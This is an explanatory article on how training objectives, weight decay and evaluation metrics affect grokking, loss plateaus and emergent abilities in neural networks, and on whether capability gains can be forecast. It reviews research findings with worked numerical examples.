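# Can the Choice of Training Objective Make AI Capability Gains Gradual and Easier to Forecast?

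## What is a training objective, and when does a capability count as sudden?

A training objective is the quantity that an algorithm minimizes or maximizes while it trains a neural network. The network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, over thousands or millions of steps, until the objective reaches a good value. Performance usually improves gradually, but some abilities are absent for most of a training run and then appear within a small part of it, and some are absent from small networks but present in large ones. Developers who want to prepare for a dangerous ability before a model has it would like more warning than these sudden gains give. Since developers choose the objective, one possible remedy is to use a different one, if that would make new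 abilities appear gradually or at least on a predictable schedule.

### Losses and gradients

Consider a network that must pick one answer out of K candidates. For each candidate it computes a logit, a raw score z that can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Language models do the same with a much longer list of candidates. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats next-word prediction as classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible answer.

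A loss function condenses the error into one number. The standard choice for classification is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer:

L = −ln p(right answer)

If the first candidate is right, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If the third is right, it is 2.41. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten answers has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30. A loss stuck at that value usually means the network has not yet learned anything about the task.

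The main alternative is mean squared error. Set y to 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, add up the squared gaps, and average over the training examples:

L = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

For the same three probabilities, this gives 0.18 if the first candidate is right and 1.33 if the third is. (Some researchers skip the softmax and apply squared error directly to the logits, which is a different objective and behaves differently.) *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) derives an upper bound of 2(1 − p)² for squared error on probabilities, where p is the probability on the right answer, so the loss on a single prediction never exceeds 2. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) presents as an advantage because a confident mistake produces a very strong correction. The advantage is less clear in practice. Hui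 and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two on standard language, speech and vision benchmarks and found that squared error did as well or better on most of them, with cross-entropy slightly ahead on vision. Squared error also appeared less sensitive to the random starting weights.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each weight w and moves the weight the other way, at a pace set by the learning rate η:

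w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Jurafsky and Martin work through one step of gradient descent for a yes-or-no classifier with inputs 3 and 2. The correct answer is "yes", but all weights start at zero, so the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the slope for each weight is the prediction minus the truth, times the input. The slopes are therefore −1.5 and −1.0 for the two inputs and −0.5 for the constant term. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.15 and 0.10, and the constant term is 0.05. The score for "yes" rises to 0.70 and its probability to 0.67, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40.

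Training adjusts a model's weights using only the slope of the loss, so two losses with the same minimum can produce learning at very different speeds. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) demonstrates this in a classifier with a single layer followed by softmax. With K possible answers and probability p on the correct one, replacing cross-entropy with squared error on the probabilities multiplies the speed of learning by K/(K − 1) · p(1 − p). At chance level, p is 1/K and the factor is also 1/K, so with 97 possible answers squared error starts out about 97 times slower. A larger learning rate could make up some of the difference, which is one reason to be careful when comparing losses at a single learning rate.

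### Penalties on the weights

The loss measures only the fit to the training examples, and many settings of the weights may fit them equally well. Regularization adds a term that favours some of these settings over others. The most common version penalizes large weights:

objective = loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.125. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 have a norm of 1 and a penalty of 0.005. If both pairs fit the data equally well, the second has the lower objective.

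Weight decay gets at the same thing through the update. Every step shrinks each weight by a small fraction, in addition to whatever the loss gradient does:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrinks a weight by 0.1% per step. If the loss gradient had no effect, 37% of the weight would remain after 1,000 steps. In plain gradient descent, weight decay and the squared penalty are equivalent, because the slope of (λ/2)w² is λw. They differ in AdamW, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient using that gradient's recent history but does not rescale the decay. The same λ can therefore shrink weights much more under one optimizer than under another.

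### Grokking, plateaus and emergence

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case of a sudden gain, in a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on tables of arithmetic. Most later work uses one of the paper's tasks, modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so it has to learn the structure from the entries alone.

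A network can get every training entry right without learning the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example using addition modulo 5. A lookup table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 makes no errors on those three sums but has no answer for 2 + 4.

In the headline run of Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached the training level only near step 1,000,000. They named this grokking, meaning generalization to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fit its training examples. The run is extreme by design, since they switched off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1 and stopped at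 100,000 steps. Generalization also took much longer with less data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries for training, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and unseen examples rose more or less together. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on images, film reviews and molecules, though this required a somewhat unusual set-up and the effects were mostly weaker.

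In a plateau and drop, the training loss itself stalls before falling. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every step used 256 freshly drawn sequences, so there was no fixed training set to memorize, and training loss and test loss were nearly identical. Both stayed high for many steps and then fell rapidly. During the plateau, the network soon got the first output right, which only requires copying the first input, but it still failed on the sums.

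Grokking and plateaus pose different problems for anyone redesigning the training objective. In grokking, the training loss is already low before the ability appears, and it barely reflects that the ability is missing. On a plateau, the loss stays high despite continued training. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports grokking in a network of about 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10. But training and test loss both stayed at the chance value of 2.30 before falling sharply, and training accuracy led test accuracy only briefly, which looks more like a plateau followed by a drop.

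An ability is emergent across model size when larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and nothing in the smaller models' scores indicated that it would appear. The comparison is between separately trained models, not between points in a single training run.

### Delay, rise width, spread and forecast error

"Sudden" can refer to several properties of a learning curve, and an intervention may change one without affecting the others. Four of these properties are measurable.

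The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, count from the first step with 99% training accuracy to the first step with 99% test accuracy. In their baseline run on addition modulo 97, those were steps 1,000 and 33,000, a delay of 32,000. Zhao divides the second step by the first instead of subtracting, which would make the same delay 33, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) requires only 98% test accuracy. The choice of threshold can create spurious patterns. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), 29 runs seemed to form two groups at a threshold of 99%, with 20 runs between steps 2,340 and 4,760 and nine between 5,700 and 46,880. At 95% they formed one group. The nine late runs had learned the task on a similar schedule to the others, but their accuracy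 then fluctuated and did not stay above 99%.

Rise width is the amount of training or compute over which an ability climbs from 10% to 90% of its final level. A rise can be wide even if it comes after a long delay. In Power and colleagues' division run, the rise happened somewhere between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, so it may well have lasted hundreds of thousands of steps, far longer than the network took to fit its training data. It looks abrupt partly because grokking plots usually have a logarithmic time axis.

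Spread is the variation between runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Across ten seeds of Ootani's task, the transition came anywhere from about the 320th to the 760th pass through the training data. Ootani's single runs had suggested three striking effects, including a task that seemed too hard for the network, but all three were accidents of the seed. Even averages over three seeds can mislead, as they did when Manir and Rupa tried six strengths of weight decay on a transformer. The best was 5, with an average delay of 24,000 steps over three seeds. When they reran that setting with five seeds, the average was 50,800, the same as the five-seed average at a weight decay of 1. They still report 5 as the optimum, but the five-seed averages don't support choosing it over 1.

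Forecast error is the gap between the predicted and the actual time (or model size) at which an ability appears. It needs to be reported with the lead time, which is how long before the event the forecast was made. Suppose a forecaster at step 10,000 predicts that an ability will appear at step 40,000, and it appears at step 50,000. The error is 20% of the actual time, and the lead time is 40,000 steps. A forecast with the same error but a lead time of only 100 steps would be of little use.

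The learning curves of two hypothetical networks show why rise width and forecast error need separate columns. Both networks fit their training data at step 1,000, and on average both reach the midpoint of their rise at step 40,000.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, to the middle of the climb | 39,000 steps | 39,000 steps |
| Rise width | 500 steps | 30,000 steps |
| Middle of the climb, across ten seeds | step 39,000 to 41,000 | step 20,000 to 60,000 |
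| Largest miss of a forecast of "step 40,000", issued at step 2,000 | 1,000 steps | 20,000 steps |

Curve A is abrupt but predictable. Its test accuracy alone gives almost no warning of the jump, but someone who knew the earlier runs could predict the timing well in advance. Curve B is gradual and, at step 2,000, unpredictable. Its advantage is that once the climb begins, there are thousands of steps in which to notice it and react. Real cases like curve A may exist. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* forecast the delays of a one-layer transformer with an average error of 17.7%, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

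Weight decay is a first example of an intervention that can change these properties separately. In a plain feed-forward network, Manir and Rupa raised it tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the average delay fell from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also reports faster generalization under stronger weight decay, with test accuracy reaching 99% at step 3,398 on average under a weight decay of 1 and at step 1,528 under 2. In Manir and Rupa's runs, the standard deviation between seeds fell roughly in proportion to the delay, so generalization came much sooner but was no more regular relative to the average. The standard deviation was 16% of the average before the change and 20% after, a difference too small to be meaningful with three seeds per setting. Doubling weight decay from 0.001 to 0.002 left the network unable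 to fit even its training data.

A test of the training objective's effect should change only the loss, the reward or the penalty, keep the network, data and optimizer fixed, and check that the network still ends up with the ability. It should then measure separately whether the change affects the delay, the rise width, the spread between seeds, and the error of a forecast made at a given lead time.

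## How much of the suddenness comes from the way ability is measured?

Many of the reported jumps across model size come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of dozens of tasks on which small language models do no better than chance and large ones do much better. It plots test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, scored close to zero on short sums and multiplications over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped well above chance at 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA family made the same jump at 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion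 scored clearly higher. The compute thresholds at which the listed abilities appear range from 9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a factor of about 28,000.

Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models stayed near it, possibly because of better data or a different architecture. When GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers wondered whether next-word prediction was the wrong objective. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion weights, still using next-word prediction. But Wei and colleagues also cite a model that gained several BIG-Bench abilities after a short extra stage of training on a different objective, filling in missing text.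 So the objective can probably affect how large a model needs to be to gain an ability, but these results don't show that it can make the gain more gradual.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Their main example is exact match, which gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit.) If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

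exact match = pᴸ

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token, p | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 on a ten-token answer cuts the average number of errors from five to two, but raises exact match only to 11%. Most of the gain in exact match comes from eliminating the last two errors. This calculation is an approximation because it assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not.

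It has a less obvious consequence once p depends on model size. For illustration, they assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N:

−ln p = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

exact match = exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Suppose the loss falls tenfold whenever the model grows a hundredfold (α = −0.5). Accuracy on a single token then climbs from 10% to 90% as the model grows about 480-fold. Exact-match accuracy on ten tokens also needs 480-fold growth to make the same climb, but the climb happens in models 100 times larger. Under these assumptions, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. The curve can still look steeper if the plot starts at a size where single-token accuracy is already well above zero and ten-token accuracy is not.

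Small tests add to the effect. With p = 0.5, a model gets only about one in 1,000 ten-token answers right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to lack the ability completely.

Multiple-choice accuracy has a different kind of threshold. The model gets a point only if the correct option has the highest probability, so its score on a single question flips from 0 to 1. Over a whole test these flips average out, unless many of them happen at about the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao) describes the general case as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the scores on a test's questions follow a normal distribution, the average score has to rise by 0.13 to take the share of questions above the threshold from 10% to 90% when the standard deviation is 0.05, and by 0.51 when it is 0.2. A threshold therefore produces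 a sudden jump only if the questions are about equally hard for the model, or if the underlying score itself changes quickly.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact match can hide gradual improvement, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that cross-entropy was already improving in small models whose test scores were flat. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right, and because they could not predict from the improving cross-entropy at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

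### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models they had access to, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. Under exact match, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and performance improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᴸ predicts. These results are good evidence that the small models had part of the ability, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the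 curve, since there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found any sign of emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice accuracy, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error on the probabilities, used here as a test score instead of a training loss.

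They also raised the possibility of chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so some combinations may look emergent by luck. (The paper puts the total at about a million combinations, but these numbers multiply to 88,000.)

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually, but their ability seemed to jump when only fully correct sequences of characters counted. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump,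 but not how many of the published jumps arose this way.

Schaeffer was less guarded than the paper when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper states in its limitations section that it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

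### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 tests with the pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

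Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option started to rise only once the loss had passed the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task, because the score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options. For example, on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second model is less overconfident, but neither model's answers depend on the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

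This objection also applies to the smooth LaMDA curves. Du and colleagues suspect that the plotted Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, and the steady gains among the smaller models were from worse than chance toward chance.

They criticize another continuous metric, the perplexity of the correct option, for a similar reason. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model assigns the text a higher probability. Xia and colleagues had found that it improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the perplexity of the wrong options can fall too, and a fall across all the options doesn't make the model better at choosing between them. In Xia and colleagues' own results, the perplexities of the correct and wrong options diverged only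 at the end of training.

The evidence for the threshold comes from successive snapshots of only three larger training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four tests. Du and colleagues also did not apply continuous metrics to the word problems. In their results, improvement starts abruptly once loss falls below 2.2, but scores then climb gradually.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, corrected the Brier score so that it no longer depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. They take the correct option's share q of the total probability on all the options and average −(q − 1)² over the questions. Across 56 models, this removed the jump in Persian question answering, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past a threshold.

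They then sorted the questions by difficulty and found opposite trends within the flat stretch before the jump. As models get larger, performance on easy questions improves and then declines, while performance on hard ones declines and then recovers. The two trends roughly cancel out until performance on easy questions starts to improve again. One hard MMLU question asks how heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned an average probability of 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to the option that would have been right without the "not". So even a continuous score can be misleading if it is averaged over the whole test.

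The jumps also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

### One run looks smooth, another sudden

Most plots of ability against model size use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds. In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds per size, the results at many sizes split into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low.

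Exact match could have caused this split, but the two clusters remained when it was replaced with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over all answers. The proportion of successful runs, and their average accuracy, mostly increased gradually with size. However, successful runs first appeared abruptly, once the network reached a minimum of three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the parallel units with which a transformer combines information from different tokens). For most seeds, the breakthrough came only at larger sizes.

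Gradual changes in the odds of success can look like a jump when only one model is trained at each size. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and that every run either succeeds or fails completely. The average over many seeds rises in a straight line. Yet a researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, with failures at every size below some point and successes at every size above it. Another researcher using different seeds could see the jump at a different size.

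Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a counting task, using 250 random seeds for each network size. Performance improved almost linearly with size for one seed and jumped suddenly for another. However, the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

Repeating full training runs of large language models would have been too expensive, so the researchers approximated them with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, 80 versions of the 500-million-weight model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant. The 1.5-billion-weight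 model consistently scored 25% or more. But the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing the answers.

In an experiment on grammar, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Among six-layer networks trained from different random seeds, most scored 100% on new sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently.

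These results don't fully support either side. The jumps in individual runs are real, since the clusters persist under a continuous metric, but the size at which a run jumps depends partly on chance. If a developer will train a model only once, a forecast should therefore give the probability of success at each size, and estimating that probability takes more than one run.

### Why smooth probabilities do not make answers predictable

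Continuous metrics might still be useful if they made scores easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlate with training compute. They first scored models by the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then scored models by the correct option's share of the total probability of the listed options, and only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little difference, and converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations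 further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The wrong options make multiple-choice accuracy harder to predict from the loss on the correct answer. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. If the other options are negligible, the correct answer's share falls from 67% to 44%, and the model's choice changes from right to wrong even though the loss on the correct answer has improved. Even the correct answer's share may not be enough to tell whether the model is right. With a share of 40% on a four-option question, the model is right if the other options have 20% each and wrong if one of them has 60%.

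Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't average out over a whole benchmark, because the score on each question depends on whether a particular wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options both tend to increase with compute, but that for any given probability of the correct option, those of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, though it is unclear whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

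This weakens Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 recommendation to use continuous metrics for forecasting. The Brier score may smooth a curve, but it does not restore the lost correlation with compute. That loss also limits what a developer can infer from a smoothly falling training loss, because next-word prediction rewards a model for making the actual next word more probable, while a multiple-choice test requires it to rank one answer above a few specific alternatives.

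### Why a smoother plot does not change when an ability becomes usable

The metric explanation works best for long answers scored by exact match, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, where the same outputs show steady improvement when researchers count the wrong tokens instead. It also covers some multiple-choice tasks, such as Persian question answering. It does not explain the late start on MMLU, which persists under metrics that correct for guessing, or the split between runs that differ only in their random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, also concludes that metrics explain some jumps but not all, and leaves open which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

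A new metric can remove the jump, but it doesn't change the model's outputs. For example, if a ten-token command works only when every token is right, a model with a token accuracy of 0.9 gets it right 35% of the time, and one with 0.99 gets it right 90% of the time. The difference between the models looks small on a plot of token accuracy, but someone who needs the command to work nine times out of ten still has to wait for the second model. If the command is dangerous, that is also when the danger becomes serious.

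A smoother metric can make a sudden gain easier to forecast. Downstream scaling laws, which predict test scores from the results of smaller models, need a quantity that changes before the ability appears. Exact match is a poor choice because it stays close to zero until late. Token accuracy is better, but small errors in predicting it become large errors in the predicted exact match. If a developer predicts a token accuracy of 0.97 and the true value is 0.99, the predicted exact match on ten tokens is 74% and the actual figure is 90%. On 100 tokens, the predicted figure is 5% and the actual figure is 37%.

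These metrics are applied after training, so if token accuracy already rises smoothly, there may be no jump inside the network for a different training loss to remove. In reinforcement learning, however, an all-or-nothing score can serve as the reward and so affect what the model learns. A smooth average loss doesn't prove that learning is smooth, since it can average over many separate skills that the model acquires abruptly at different times.

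## Why can a network fit its training data long before it learns the rule?

During the delay in grokking, a network's weights keep changing without visibly affecting training or test accuracy. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what changes and why it takes so long. These explanations overlap despite their different names. In one simple model, a short calculation gives the length of the delay.

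### A circuit that grows while test accuracy is flat

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and then worked out from its weights how it computes the answer. They trained it on 30% of all possible input pairs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fit those examples but generalized only after around 10,000 steps.

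Its method resembles adding hours on a clock face. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where the frequency k is the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 values. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as taking the remainder does. Each candidate answer c gets a logit of roughly

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

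where αₖ is the weight of each frequency. If c is right, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high: at k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the same wrong answer gets a total of 1.40 and the right one gets 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Manir and Rupa found similar structure in networks trained on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies accounted for about 75% of the energy in the number representations of two feed-forward networks and 98.5% in a transformer's, though the frequencies differed between networks.

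Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the finished circuit, the part of the network that carries out this computation, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an ability shows up in behaviour. The restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss measures the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It is low as long as memorized answers are enough, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

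The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 steps, with no sign of the circuit. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the weight norm shrank. The test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the weight norm fell sharply and the memorized answers disappeared. The circuit was therefore largely in place before test accuracy jumped.

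This is strong evidence that a sudden gain can hide gradual learning, but it doesn't show how to forecast one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

### Competition between two circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that training builds a second circuit, even when memorized answers already give perfect training accuracy, because the objective can still improve. Once the network's answers are correct, cross-entropy keeps falling as its logits grow, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights this requires. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, the one that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Given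 enough data, that is the generalizing circuit, but it takes over later because it is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each kind of circuit. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made both tables equally fast to learn, test loss fell together with training loss, and when they made the generalizing table less efficient, test loss never fell.

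A memorizing circuit should also become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example, whereas a rule covers new examples without extra storage. Measurements on addition modulo 113 were consistent with this. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits as the number of examples grew, and generalizing networks did not. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should be the more efficient solution.

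This led Varma and colleagues to predict an effect they had not seen reported, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network on the full table until it was perfect, then continued training on a small part of the table. If that part was below the critical size, test accuracy fell back to nearly zero. The network's final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained networks on amounts of data close to the critical size, looking for ones that generalize late and only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs did so, including one that ended at 83% accuracy.

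These confirmed predictions make circuit efficiency the best-tested explanation for small transformers trained with weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, since Power and colleagues had already observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions, but more weakly. They attribute the sharpness of the jump to arithmetic's lack of circuits with intermediate speed and efficiency, whereas they expect the many circuits used in language modelling to vary widely in both.

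### A weight norm at which networks generalize

*Omnigrok* explains the delay through weight norm alone. Its authors, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, measured the lowest training loss that a network can reach at each norm, and the test loss that goes with it. Plotted against norm, the training loss looks like an L: it is high for very small weights and close to zero everywhere above a certain size. The test loss looks like a U, with its minimum in a narrow "Goldilocks" zone. A network that starts with a norm above this zone quickly finds a solution that fits the training data, and from there only regularization moves it towards the zone. If weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially from w₀ to the right size w_c, the wait is about

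t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

Halving weight decay doubles the wait, and so does starting with weights four times too large instead of two times.

The three researchers trained small student networks to imitate another network. With initial weights twice the standard size, the student did not generalize without weight decay, generalized slowly with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. It fit the training data equally fast at every non-zero decay they tried. Students with half-size initial weights generalized quickly at every setting. Arithmetic is unusual because networks grok even with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues think this happens because memorizing the answers to individual pairs pushes the network's norm far above its starting value, and the network has to memorize them until it finds a useful arrangement of the numbers.

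Manir and Rupa measured the norm at which six networks first reached 99% test accuracy. In the five networks of equal width, the root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, though the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. They conclude that the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, affects how fast a network reaches this norm but not the norm itself. They report that a network with the activation ReLU took 6.9 times as long as one with GELU, but the GELU network also had twice the weight decay. At equal weight decay the ratio was 3.3. They ran each setting only once, and in each run the norm had nearly levelled off by the time the network generalized, so the similar norms are weaker evidence for a threshold than they may seem.

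Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) raise a theoretical objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. In many feed-forward networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the logits by some power of that constant and leaves every prediction unchanged. Such a network can make the same predictions at any norm, so the Goldilocks zone must result from how training proceeds at each norm. They give this as the reason for studying the training process itself.

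### From fixed features to learned ones

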